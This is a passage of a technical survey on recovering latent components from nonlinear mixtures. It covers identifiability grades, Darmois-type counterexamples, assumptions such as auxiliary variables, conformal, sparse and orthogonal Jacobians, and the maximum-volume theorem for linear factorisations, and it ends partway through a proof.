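# Recovering latent components from nonlinear mixtures by volume maximisation, and what this says about the meaning of learned features

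## Latent components, mixing functions and what it means to recover them

Many kinds of data reflect the combined effect of a few unmeasured causes. A few facts about a scene, such as where the objects are and where the light comes from, may determine nearly all of the many pixel values in a photograph of it. The thousands of gene readings from a cell may depend on a much smaller number of biological processes. Statisticians call these hidden causes latent variables. Inferring them from the data alone goes by several names, including factor analysis, blind source separation, independent component analysis and, in machine learning, disentanglement.

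Very different sets of hidden quantities can explain the same observations equally well, and collecting more data does not solve this problem. Identifiability theory is the study of when this happens and which assumptions prevent it. Anyone who trains a network and interprets one of its internal numbers as "the lighting" is assuming that no very different set of quantities would explain the data equally well, whether or not they can justify that assumption.

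### The mixing model

The model is x = f(s), where s = (s₁, …, s_d) contains the d latent components, x = (x₁, …, x_m) contains the m observed features, and the mixing function f maps s to x. Both s and f are unknown. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) gives object positions and lighting as typical components and pixels as typical features.

The 3DIdent test collection gives realistic sizes for d and m. According to *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021), each picture shows a teapot under a spotlight, and ten numbers determine the scene: three for the teapot's position, three for its rotation, one for the spotlight's position, and three for the hues of the teapot, ground and light. So d is 10, and the rendering software acts as f. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), which builds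 on the collection, gives the picture size as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so m is 150,528.

3DIdent is designed so that different scenes give different pictures. It shows a teapot because a rotationally symmetric object looks the same after a turn, and no method could then infer the turn from the picture. The teapot, light and ground have different colour saturations, so that the teapot always stands out from the ground. In the model, this means that f has to be one-to-one. The usual theory also assumes that m is at least d, that there is no noise, and that f is smooth with a smooth inverse.

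Under these assumptions, the data fill only a thin part of the space that contains them. Almost every picture made of random pixel values looks like static. The pictures that show a teapot under a lamp form a curved surface inside the 150,528-dimensional space of all pictures, and from any point on that surface one can move in ten independent directions. With one component the surface would be a curve, and with two it would be a curved sheet.

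### Encoder, decoder and exact reconstruction

An autoencoder is a pair of functions, usually neural networks, that are trained together. The encoder maps an observation x to a short list of numbers called the code, written ŝ, and the decoder maps the code back to an observation. Reconstruction is exact when decoding the code of x returns x for every x on the data surface. In practice, training reduces the average squared difference between x and its reconstruction.

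This procedure does not use the true components. Exact reconstruction requires the code, which has d numbers, to keep everything that distinguishes one possible picture from another, because a decoder cannot return two different pictures for the same code. But the procedure does not determine how the code arranges that information among its d coordinates.

### The Jacobian, its rank and its volume

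Much of the theory about f works with its local slopes. The Jacobian of f at a point s is the m-by-d matrix of partial derivatives, with ∂xᵢ/∂sⱼ in row i and column j. Suppose that only two components vary, the position of the lamp and the position of an object, and that the camera has three pixels. At one particular scene the Jacobian might look like this:

| | lamp position s₁ | object position s₂ |
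|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 | 1 | 0 |
| pixel 2 | 2 | −2 |
| pixel 3 | −2 | 1 |

A row describes how one observed feature responds to all the components. Pixel 2 brightens at a rate of 2 as the lamp moves and darkens at a rate of 2 as the object moves, while pixel 1 does not change when the object moves. The sum of the absolute values in a row, its L1 norm, measures how strongly the components together affect that feature. Here the three norms are 1, 4 and 3.

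Each column of the Jacobian describes how one component changes all the features, and for pictures we can view it as an image of differences. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) consider a white square that slides sideways across a black frame. A small step changes only thin strips at the square's left and right edges, and the amount of change per step is the same wherever the square is. If the square can also grow, the amount depends on its size. In general the Jacobian varies from point to point, which makes f nonlinear.

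The matrix above has full rank, since neither column is a multiple of the other. If the second column were (½, 1, −1), half of the first, the rank would be one. Moving the object would then have the same effect on the picture, to first order, as moving the lamp half as far. A small shift of the lamp could therefore cancel a small shift of the object, and the picture would not register that direction in latent space. Requiring the mixing function to have a smooth inverse rules this out. Requiring only that it be one-to-one is not enough, since s³ is one-to-one but its derivative is zero at s = 0.

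The Jacobian volume is the square root of det(JᵀJ), where JᵀJ is the table of dot products between the columns of J. In the example, those products are 9 and 5 on the diagonal and −6 off it, so the determinant is 45 − 36 = 9 and the volume is 3. A tiny square of lamp and object positions therefore becomes a parallelogram in pixel space with three times the area. The columns have lengths 3 and √5, so they would span an area of about 6.7 if they were at right angles. They point in partly opposite directions, which reduces the area by more than half. The volume is zero when the Jacobian loses rank.

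### A perfect autoencoder with a mixed code

Suppose one autoencoder encodes each picture as (s₁, s₂), with the lamp component first and the object component second, and uses f as its decoder. Another encodes each picture as (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂). Its decoder recovers s₁ and s₂ by taking half the sum and half the difference of the two code numbers, then applies f. Both autoencoders reconstruct every picture without error.

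The second code is useless to someone who wants to read the lamp's position from a single coordinate. With the lamp at 3 and the object at 1, the code is (4, 2). With the lamp at 1 and the object at 3, it is (4, −2), so the first coordinate stays the same even though the lamp has moved.

The mixing can also be nonlinear, as in the code (s₁, s₂ + s₁²). Its first coordinate is the lamp and its second is a blend of both components. The decoder squares the first number, subtracts the result from the second, and applies f. This change of coordinates preserves area in latent space, so the new decoder's Jacobian has the same volume as that of f at every scene. Neither the reconstruction error nor the volume alone distinguishes this code from the true one.

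Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, describe this ambiguity in general form. For any invertible map h of the latent space, f(s) equals f(h⁻¹(h(s))), so the code h(s) with the decoder f∘h⁻¹ fits the data as well as the true pair, s and f. Using a larger network or training for longer cannot show which pair is the true one, because both reproduce every possible picture without error.

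### Identifiability and its grades

Identifiability is therefore a property of the whole set of solutions that fit the data, so a single training run cannot demonstrate it. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. Its counterexample is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is not negative. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a million tosses would give a precise estimate of the ratio but would not determine μ or σ individually.

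Nelson and colleagues restate the definition for trained networks in terms of the training loss. They consider every parameter setting that minimises the expected loss on unlimited data. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a family of maps if, for any two of these settings, some map in the family turns one representation into the other. This amounts to agreement between runs, but the matching representations may still fail to recover the latent components. Structural identifiability is stronger because it requires the representation at every minimiser to match the actual latent components, again up to the family.

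The size of the family depends on the assumptions. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, show that a change of latent coordinates is undetectable exactly when it carries one permitted mixing function into another and one permitted distribution of the components into another. Permitting fewer functions or distributions can only shrink the set of undetectable changes. For instance, if the components are independent standard Gaussians and f may be any linear map, every rotation is undetectable. Requiring the independent components to be non-Gaussian rules out the rotations in the linear case, but independence is not enough to identify the components when f may be any nonlinear function.

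Four families come up again and again.

| Recovery up to | Code in terms of the components | What one code coordinate holds |
|---|---|---|
| any invertible map | ŝ = h(s) | possibly a blend of all components, of unknown form |
| a linear map | ŝ = As, with A invertible | a weighted sum with unknown weights |
| a rotation | ŝ = Rs | a weighted sum, with distances between scenes intact |
| component-wise maps | ŝᵢ = ρᵢ(s_π(i)) | one component, on an unknown scale |

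Exact reconstruction already guarantees the first grade when the code has d numbers. Linear recovery is much stronger, because someone who already has labels for the lamp can find it in the code with an ordinary linear regression, although no single coordinate need correspond to it. Nelson and colleagues describe a result of this grade for GPT-type language models, in which perfect optimisation on unlimited data would yield the same next-to-last layer every time, up to an unknown linear map. Training runs would therefore agree with each other, but this doesn't establish that they recover the true components.

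They also prove approximate recovery up to a rigid transformation, essentially a rotation, when the network's outputs are identifiable and the decoder hardly distorts distances. A rotated code keeps similar scenes close together and different scenes far apart. But its individual coordinates can still mix the components as badly as those of the sum-and-difference code above, which is a 45-degree rotation combined with a flip and a change of scale.

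The last row defines component-wise identifiability, where π is a reordering of the components and each ρᵢ is an invertible function of one number. This grade keeps the components separate, but it does not refine the rotation grade, because each ρᵢ may stretch its axis unevenly and so change distances that a rotation would preserve. The lamp's coordinate may run from right to left, use strange units and be listed seventh, but it changes whenever the lamp moves and only then. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) reaches this grade in two steps. It first recovers functions of the single components up to a linear map, then reduces that map to a reordering under a further assumption on the components' distributions. A looser variant separates blocks of components but leaves the components within each block mixed. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and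 Traditional Representation Learning*, regard this variant as often more realistic.

The grade of recovery needed depends on the task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy count a task as safe if its result is the same under every change of coordinates that the model allows. If those changes are rotations, measuring the distance between two scenes is safe, but naming coordinate 7 is not and requires component-wise recovery.

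### Why the uniqueness of a code matters for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, as weighted sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder determines which directions are active and the coefficient of each, and its decoder adds up the directions scaled by their coefficients. Training balances reconstruction error against the number or size of the active coefficients.

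Researchers often interpret single directions as concepts, such as a topic or a syntactic pattern, and strengthen or suppress them to steer a model. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, object that training twice on the same data may give different dictionaries and codes. They also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, because some dictionaries allow several sparse codes that reconstruct the same activations equally well. In such cases, a "concept" may depend on the training run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them, even if training is stable. Theorems about the mixing model also have limited application to SAEs, because an SAE's dictionary usually has many more directions than the activations have dimensions, which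 violates the assumption that m is at least d.

### The claim to be examined

At NeurIPS 2025, Nguyen and Fu presented a theorem on component-wise recovery from nonlinear mixtures with m at least d. It concerns encoder–decoder pairs that reconstruct exactly and whose decoder Jacobians keep the L1 norm of every row below a fixed bound. Any such pair with the largest expected log Jacobian volume has a code that satisfies ŝᵢ = ρᵢ(s_π(i)) for every i, provided that at each point the components influence the observed features in sufficiently diverse ways. The components may depend on one another, every component may affect every feature, and the method needs no labels or other side information. The diversity condition requires at least 2d observed features, so the three-pixel camera above would fail it, while a 3DIdent picture has more than enough features. The theorem assumes noiseless, unlimited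 data and networks flexible enough to represent the optimal solution, and it does not guarantee that training will find that solution.

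## Impossibility proofs and the assumptions that avoid them

The volume theorem does not assume that the latent components are independent, which is the assumption statisticians tried first. Independence means, for example, that knowing where the lamp is gives no information about where the object is. If the mixture is linear, x = As with an invertible matrix A, and at most one component is Gaussian, then any linear code with independent coordinates equals the true components up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. A weighted sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so an algorithm can find the components by searching for the least Gaussian directions in the data.

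This guarantee fails when f can be nonlinear. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999), Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that separate, unordered samples always have many codes with independent coordinates, most of which mix the true components.

### Independent coordinates that are still mixed

The oldest construction, which Darmois published in 1952, needs only two observed features. The first code coordinate is the first feature x₁, say a pixel. The second is the fraction of observations with the same x₁ that have a smaller x₂. This fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. The code has independent coordinates and loses no information, yet its first coordinate is just a pixel, which may depend on both the lamp and the object. The same construction works with almost any smooth function of x₁ and x₂ as the first coordinate.

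Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) add in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction gives independent coordinates even when the true components depend on each other. The independence of a network's learned coordinates is therefore no evidence that they match the true components, or even that the true components were independent.

They also describe a counterexample that leaves the distribution of the components unchanged. Suppose the lamp and object positions are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1.

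1. Convert each position separately to a standard Gaussian value, by finding the point on the bell curve with the same fraction of probability below it. A position of 0.9 becomes 1.28, and 0.5 becomes 0.
2. Rotate the pair of Gaussian values by 45 degrees. Two independent standard Gaussians form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so the rotated values are again independent standard Gaussians.
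3. Convert each value back to a number between 0 and 1 by reversing step 1.

| | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| lamp and object | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| as Gaussian values | 1.28, 0 | 1.28, 1.28 |
| after the rotation | 0.91, 0.91 | 0, 1.81 |
| new coordinates | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.50, 0.97 |

The lamp is in the same place in both scenes, but the first new coordinate falls from 0.82 to 0.50 because the object has moved. Over all scenes, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, like the old ones. If a is the whole three-step map, an encoder that returns a(s) and a decoder f∘a⁻¹ reconstruct every picture and produce the correct distribution of pictures. The rotation mixes the components unless it only swaps or flips the axes.

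A map such as a, which rearranges the latent space without changing the distribution on it, is called measure-preserving. Hyvärinen and Pajunen gave another example, in which the rotation angle depends on the distance from a chosen point and shrinks to zero at some radius. The code is exactly right outside that radius but mixes the components inside it, so checking it against labelled scenes from outside the radius would reveal no error.

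Maximising volume does not remove these counterexamples either. If p is the density of the components, a measure-preserving map a satisfies log |det J_a(s)| = log p(s) − log p(a(s)). Since a(s) has the same distribution as s, the two terms on the right have the same average, and composing the decoder with a does not change its expected log volume. So in the volume criterion, the bound on the Jacobian's rows has to exclude the counterexamples.

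### The consequence for disentanglement

Before 2018, many researchers trained autoencoders with penalties that favoured independent code coordinates, hoping to recover the factors behind the data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that recovering these factors is impossible in general without built-in preferences in both the models and the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the proof as a slight variation on Darmois's construction.

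Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experimental comparison of such methods. The penalties had their intended effect, but they could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. Better disentanglement did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the scores used to measure disentanglement did not always agree.

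The theorem proves that wrong solutions exist, and the experiments suggest that training reaches them, but neither proves that every learned feature is wrong. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) say in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that unsupervised methods often recover meaningful representations. They cite evidence that training a variational autoencoder pushes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian towards being orthogonal. If so, training adds an unstated assumption, and whether a feature has meaning depends on whether that assumption suits the data.

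### Auxiliary variables

One way to avoid the impossibility result is to record an auxiliary variable u for each observation, such as its time, its class or the patient it came from. The theorems assume that the components are independent once u is fixed, and that their distributions change enough as u changes. A map that preserves the components' distribution for one value of u will usually alter it for another.

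Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for data that come in segments. In segment τ, the log density of component i is bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_{τ,i} qᵢ(sᵢ), where only the weight λ changes from segment to segment. If g is the inverse of f, the log density of an observation x is the sum of these terms at sᵢ = gᵢ(x), plus log |det J_g(x)|. This last term is the difficult one, since it contains the unknown nonlinear function, but it is the same in every segment. Subtracting the formula for segment 0 removes it, along with the bᵢ. For two models that fit the data equally well, what remains is

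Σᵢ α_{τ,i} qᵢ(gᵢ(x)) = Σᵢ α̃_{τ,i} q̃ᵢ(g̃ᵢ(x)),

where α_{τ,i} = λ_{τ,i} − λ_{0,i} and the tildes mark the rival model. Each segment gives one such linear equation. With enough sufficiently different segments, one can solve for the rival's functions q̃ᵢ(g̃ᵢ(x)) as linear combinations of the true ones. Linear independent component analysis then separates them, provided that the components are also independent over the whole data set.

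The method recovers qᵢ(sᵢ), which may contain less information than sᵢ. If only the spread of the lamp's position around the centre changes between segments, qᵢ is a square, and the code cannot distinguish a lamp on the left from one equally far to the right. The method can also require data from many values of u. For d Gaussian components, *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) gives the requirement as more than 2d values, or more than 20 for a scene with ten components.

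In time series, each component's past can replace u, since independent components must stay independent at every time lag. But if a photographer usually puts the lamp behind the object, and no recorded variable explains this habit, the assumption of conditional independence is false.

### Restricting the mixing function

The other main approach restricts the mixing functions. The post-nonlinear model mixes the components linearly and then distorts each observed feature separately, so that xᵢ = aᵢ((As)ᵢ). Nguyen and Fu accept this model for hyperspectral imaging and audio separation but consider it too specific for most representation learning. It would not suit camera images, because an object that moves in front of another blocks it from view instead of adding to a linear sum.

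Conformal functions preserve angles, so the columns of their Jacobian are perpendicular and equally long. For ten components, this puts 54 constraints on the Jacobian at every point. Buchholz and colleagues proved that if f is conformal and there are three or more independent components, at most one of them Gaussian, the mixtures determine the components up to order, sign, shift and one common scale. Two components require slightly different conditions. The proof relies on a nineteenth-century theorem by Liouville that an angle-preserving map from a space of three or more dimensions to itself can only combine shifts, rotations, scalings and inversions.

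Volume-preserving functions satisfy only one constraint, det J = 1, which is far too weak to make them identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues proved that this is true even if the exact distribution of the components is known. They compare conformal maps to rigid solids, which one can only turn and shift, and volume-preserving maps to incompressible fluids, which one can also stir. In three or more dimensions, a volume-preserving map can send any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length. Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that volume-preserving functions become identifiable if the data come in at least two labelled classes with different but overlapping distributions. These models keep the volume constant, whereas the volume criterion maximises it.

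Piecewise affine functions, such as ReLU networks, divide the latent space into regions and apply a different affine map in each. Kivva and colleagues showed in 2022 that if the components are independent and each follows a mixture of Gaussians, the outputs of such a function determine the components up to order, scale and shift. Gaussian mixtures help because any small piece of one determines the whole curve, so two mixtures that agree inside one region agree everywhere. Wu extends this approach to decoders that jump between regions or send several codes to the same observation. His main result recovers the decoder only up to an affine map of the latent space, which can still mix the components. To separate them, he also assumes they are independent within each Gaussian cluster. This does not require observing which cluster each data point came from.

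Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, reverse these roles. Their mixing function is real analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point, while the density of each component has a kink. The standard example is the Laplace density, which rises to a sharp peak and falls away on either side. Suppose that a map h turns the true components into those of a rival model, and that every component in both models has density ρ. Then

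Σᵢ log ρ(sᵢ) − Σᵢ log ρ(hᵢ(s)) = log |det J_h(s)|.

The right-hand side is analytic, so the left-hand side cannot have a kink. But because the density has a sharp peak at zero, the first sum has a kink wherever some component sᵢ equals zero. The second sum must cancel this kink, so one coordinate of h must be zero exactly where sᵢ is. This pairs each learned coordinate with one component, and comparing Taylor series shows that the two are equal up to sign and shift. The rotated-Gaussian map is no longer a counterexample, because converting a kinked density to a Gaussian requires a non-analytic function.

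### Why a proof for a function class may not carry over to a network

Manring and Huang tested their theorem on simulated mixtures of 15 components. They measured recovery by MCC, the mean correlation between matched true and learned components, which is 1 for perfect recovery. On one type of mixture, MCC averaged 0.965 for Laplace components. It averaged 0.514 for Gaussian components, which the theorem does not cover, and was even lower for two kinds that the theorem does cover: 0.484 for Laplace components with their tails cut off and 0.453 for components with a triangular density.

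They had predicted these two failures. Both densities are confined to a bounded interval, and on a closed and bounded region analytic functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well, including a measure-preserving counterexample. The permitted class therefore contains a near-copy of the counterexample, even though it excludes the exact one. A network flexible enough to learn any mixing function can also learn this near-copy, and will then fit the data almost perfectly. Manring and Huang point out that piecewise affine networks have the same weakness. They conclude that a practitioner needs substantive knowledge of how the data arose, which choosing a flexible network from an identifiable class does not provide.

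This warning applies to any theorem that excludes wrong solutions only because they fall just outside a function class. It applies less to criteria that score the Jacobian itself, because if a counterexample scores clearly worse than the true solution, a function close to the counterexample in both values and slopes will also score worse.

Manring and Huang also trained ten models on the daily returns of 15 stocks. Pairs of models agreed with an average MCC of 0.871 under a Laplace assumption and 0.516 under a Gaussian one. The true components of these returns are unknown, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the models recovered them.

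### Orthogonal influences

Gresele and colleagues assume that the effect of one component on the mixture is not tuned to the effect of another. For example, when microphones record several people talking at once at a party, the speakers have not chosen their positions in relation to each other or to the microphones. Gresele and colleagues call this idea independent mechanism analysis, and formalise it by requiring the columns of the Jacobian to be orthogonal.

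The departure from this condition is measured by the sum of the logarithms of the column lengths minus the log volume, which is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. The Jacobian of the three-pixel camera has columns of lengths 3 and √5 and a volume of 3, so its departure is log √5, or about 0.80. For given column lengths, the condition therefore holds when the volume is as large as possible. The volume criterion limits the rows instead.

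The assumption has some justification, because independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost orthogonal. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) proves a version of this for a family of mixing functions whose Jacobian columns are locally independent random draws with no preferred direction. But the effects of real components need not be random. For example, moving a lamp and raising its brightness may change many of the same pixels in the same direction.

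Orthogonality excludes some of the known counterexamples. Gresele and colleagues proved that Darmois's construction violates it whenever some of the observed features depend on each other. In 1,000 simulated two-component mixtures, the measured violation was clearly above zero for every Darmois solution they trained. They also proved that orthogonality excludes rotated-Gaussian maps, but only for conformal true mixing functions.

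Some counterexamples still satisfy the requirement that the Jacobian's columns be orthogonal. Converting each component to a Gaussian separately gives a diagonal Jacobian, whose columns are orthogonal, and rotating the result keeps them orthogonal. So when the observed data are Gaussian, every rotation meets the requirement. Buchholz and colleagues used polar coordinates to extend this argument to any smooth, rotationally symmetric distribution.

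They consider these cases exceptional and conjecture that typical orthogonal mixtures are identifiable, but they proved only a local result. If f changes gradually from a known starting function, and its behaviour near the edges of the latent domain is known throughout, then no other gradual change in the interior can keep the columns orthogonal and give the same data. This is false for unrestricted functions, as the rotations that fade out with distance show. However, the result does not rule out a wrong solution that cannot be reached from the true one by gradual change. In August 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* still described it as unknown whether orthogonality alone gives full identifiability.

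### Sparse influences

A sparse Jacobian has many zeros because each component affects only some of the observed features. Mixing the components tends to destroy these zeros. Pixel 1 of the three-pixel camera has the row (1, 0), but in the sum-and-difference code its row becomes (½, ½). Choosing the decoder whose Jacobian has the most zeros should therefore favour the true components.

Counting zeros can identify the true decoder only if the pattern of zeros is informative enough. Pixel 2, with the row (2, −2), responds to the difference of the two positions, and in the mixed code its row becomes (0, 2). If the camera were linear, both decoders would have exactly one zero, so counting zeros would not distinguish them. A condition from Yujia Zheng, Ignavier Ng and Kun Zhang (2022) excludes such ties. It requires that for every component, there is a group of features that all depend on that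 component and have no other component in common. The camera does not meet this condition because both pixels that respond to the object also respond to the lamp. Adding a fourth pixel that responds only to the object would satisfy it, and the true decoder would then have two zeros while the mixed one would have one.

Methods of this kind need neither independent components nor auxiliary data, so they are the most closely related to the volume theorem. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026), which relies on sparsity, argues that this assumption is well motivated in many practical cases and suggests replacing it with diverse influence or orthogonality where it fails.

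Sparsity in real mixing functions is hard to measure directly because the functions are unknown. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) examined a related case where the true function is known. For eight simulated robotics tasks, they computed the Jacobian, which describes how each variable in the robot's next state depends on each variable in its current state. In four of the tasks, between 5.25% and 18.75% of the Jacobian's entries stayed at zero throughout, while in the other four none did. Many more entries were zero only some of the time. For example, the Jacobian had more zeros when a robotic finger was not touching an object than when it was pushing the object.

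These Jacobians link one state to the next, so they are only indirect evidence about how components produce observations. But pictures probably behave similarly. In any one scene, a small object affects only the pixels around it, but if it can move anywhere, it affects each pixel in at least one scene. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a dependence as present if the derivative is nonzero at any point in the latent space, so the object's column has no zeros under that definition.

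### Recovering less than every component

Zheng and colleagues ask what can still be recovered when the pattern of influence is too dense to isolate each component. Suppose one part of a picture depends on the lamp's position and the teapot's hue, and another on the lamp's position and the ground's hue. Comparing the two parts distinguishes what they share from what affects only one, so the lamp's position and the two hues can be recovered separately. If the lamp's brightness also affects both parts, the code may mix it with the lamp's position, but not with either hue.

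The theorem requires the density of the components to be positive everywhere and the rows of the Jacobian to vary enough from scene to scene. The learned decoder must also have no more nonzero entries than the true one. The true decoder may be nearly dense, since a single missing influence can be informative. But if every component affects every feature, comparing which components the features depend on reveals nothing. In simulations, Zheng and colleagues obtained high MCC when the pattern of influences was diverse enough to isolate each component, but not when it was fully dense.

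*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) allows dense Jacobians and dependent components, but it too recovers only groups of components. The data come from several labelled domains, such as handwritten digits in different colours, which share a distribution of content (which digit it is) and differ in style (the colour). Small changes in content must move the data at right angles to small changes in style, but changes to two components in the same group may move the data at any angle to each other. The method then recovers content and style as separate groups, each up to an invertible map that can mix all the components within it.

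They also show that the content is still recoverable if the angles are only roughly right, because that part of the proof uses only the differences between domains. The learned style may then contain traces of content, and their bound on these traces depends on the error in the angle, how strongly content affects the data, and how close the learned style Jacobian is to losing rank.

### Dependent components, no labels and dense influence

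| Route | Latent components | Extra data | Mixing function | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auxiliary variable | independent given u | u for every observation | smooth and invertible | a function of each component |
| conformal | independent | none | preserves angles | each component |
| piecewise affine | independent within Gaussian clusters | none | affine in each region | each component |
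| kinked density | independent, with a known density | none | real analytic | each component |
| orthogonal columns | independent | none | orthogonal Jacobian columns | local results only |
| sparse Jacobian | may be dependent | none | influences isolate each component | each component |
| content and style | may be dependent | domain labels | orthogonal between the two groups | two groups |

No result in the table recovers every component from unlabelled data when the components are dependent, the Jacobian is dense and the form of f is left open. Piecewise affine models come close, because unobserved clusters can make the components dependent overall, but they fix the form of both the decoder and the distribution. Nguyen and Fu also mention earlier work that identifies dependent components for particular types of f, such as post-nonlinear mixtures.

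The missing case is common. In gene readings from single cells, for example, several biological processes may rise and fall together, each may affect most of the measured genes, and there may be no label that makes the processes independent. Nguyen and Fu's theorem is meant for such data.

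## Theorems for linear mixtures: choosing the factorisation of largest volume

When the mixture is linear, a known method from matrix factorisation can recover dependent components from unlabelled data, even if every component affects every feature. It uses volume to choose among the solutions that fit. Nguyen and Fu extended the idea to nonlinear mixtures by applying the same geometry to the rows of the Jacobian at each point.

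A linear mixture has the form X = WH, where each column of the m-by-n matrix X is one observation of m features. Row i of the m-by-d matrix W holds the influence of every component on feature i, and column j of the d-by-n matrix H holds the values of the components in observation j. In hyperspectral imaging, for example, a camera records each pixel of a landscape in many narrow wavelength bands. Each column of W is the spectrum of one material, such as water or soil, and each column of H gives the proportions of the materials in one pixel.

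X alone does not determine W and H, because WH = (WT)(T⁻¹H) for any invertible d-by-d matrix T. This is the linear case of the ambiguity between f and f∘h⁻¹, and the sum-and-difference code is one example. Spectra and proportions cannot be negative, which rules out many choices of T but often leaves infinitely many.

### Enlarging one factor shrinks the other

The volume of W is the square root of det(WᵀW). For a linear mixture, W is also the Jacobian at every point, so this is the Jacobian volume. The volume of H is the square root of det(HHᵀ), and it grows as the component values spread out over the observations. Replacing W by WT and H by T⁻¹H multiplies the volume of W by |det T| and divides the volume of H by the same number. If the fit is exact, minimising the volume of one factor is therefore the same as maximising the volume of the other, so the labels "minimum-volume" and "maximum-volume"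 are ambiguous unless one specifies the factor.

Minimum-volume nonnegative factorisation minimises the volume of W while requiring the entries in each column of H to be nonnegative and sum to 1. Each observation is then a weighted average of the columns of W, so it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. With three materials the hull is a triangle, and minimising the volume means looking for the smallest triangle that contains the data. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh and Gillis, 2026) shows that maximising the volume of H gives the same answer when there is no noise. Both versions recover the true factors if the columns of H are sufficiently spread out.

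*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) applies the minimum-volume rule to recordings of behaviour. Several demonstrators choose among the same hidden actions with different frequencies, so what happens next is a different mixture of the same action effects for each demonstrator. The rule selects the least spread-out action effects that still explain the data. Schur calls this conservative because it attributes to the actions only the variation needed to explain the differences between demonstrators.

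In *Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors*, Qi, Chen and van der Heijden (2026) maximise the volume of W, which makes its columns as distinct as possible. Vu Thanh and Gillis's method has the same name, but on noiseless data it has the opposite effect on W. The two methods also rely on different assumptions, because each requires the vectors of the factor whose volume it maximises to be widely spread.

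### The theorem and its condition

Tatli and Erdogan (2021) gave a general version in *Polytopic Matrix Factorization*. They assume that the vectors in one factor lie in a known polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, and choose the factorisation that maximises the determinant of that factor. In their notation, each of these vectors holds the component values of one observation. Transposing X swaps the two factors, so the theorem also applies when the bounded vectors are the rows of W, the case relevant to the Jacobian.

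The relevant polytope is the L1 ball, the set of vectors whose entries have absolute values that add up to at most 1. In two dimensions it is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and in three it is an octahedron. In d dimensions, the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it is a round ball of radius 1/√d, which touches each flat side at its centre. In the diamond, this is a disc of radius 0.707 that touches the sides at (±½, ±½).

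The rows of W meet the sufficiently scattered condition if two things hold:

1. Their convex hull contains the largest inscribed ellipsoid.
2. The boundary of the hull touches the ellipsoid only at the points where the L1 ball itself touches it.

Suppose that this condition holds and that H has rank d. Tatli and Erdogan proved that, among all exact factorisations of X whose left factor also has rows in the L1 ball, any with the largest det(WᵀW) equals the true one up to the order and signs of the components. If the components are measured in other units, the L1 ball is stretched along the axes, and their scales are also undetermined.

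The theorem makes no assumption about how the components are distributed, beyond the rank of H, so they may be dependent or Gaussian. Linear independent component analysis cannot distinguish Gaussian components from a rotation of them, but here the rotation also rotates the rows of W, which usually pushes some of them out of the L1 ball.

### Why no other factorisation is larger

Any other left factor has the form WT, and its volume is |det T| times that of W. The proof therefore has to show that the bound on the rows of WT implies |det T| ≤ 1.

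The bound is easier to use when written in terms of sign vectors, whose entries are all +1 or −1. The L1 norm of a vector is its largest dot product with any sign vector, since matching each sign to the sign of the corresponding entry gives the sum of the absolute values. So a row w of W stays within the bound after multiplication by T exactly when w·(Tu) ≤ 1 for every sign vector u.

This means that Tu lies in the polar set of the rows. The polar set of a shape contains every vector y with y·w ≤ 1 for all w in the shape. A larger shape has a smaller polar set. For instance, the polar set of a ball of radius r is a ball of radius 1/r, and the polar set of the diamond is the square with corners (±1, ±1). Abdolali, Barbarino and Gillis (2024) use this reversal in *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* to turn a minimum-volume problem into a maximum-volume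 one. In the present proof, the hull of the rows contains a ball of radius 1/√d, so its polar set lies inside a ball of radius √d. Every Tu therefore has length at most √d.

The main step is a lemma about d × d matrices T: if ‖Tu‖ ≤ √d for every sign vector u, then |det T| ≤ 1, with equality only if T is orthogonal. Tatli and Erdogan prove the lemma with singular values, but it can also be proved using only the lengths of T's columns.

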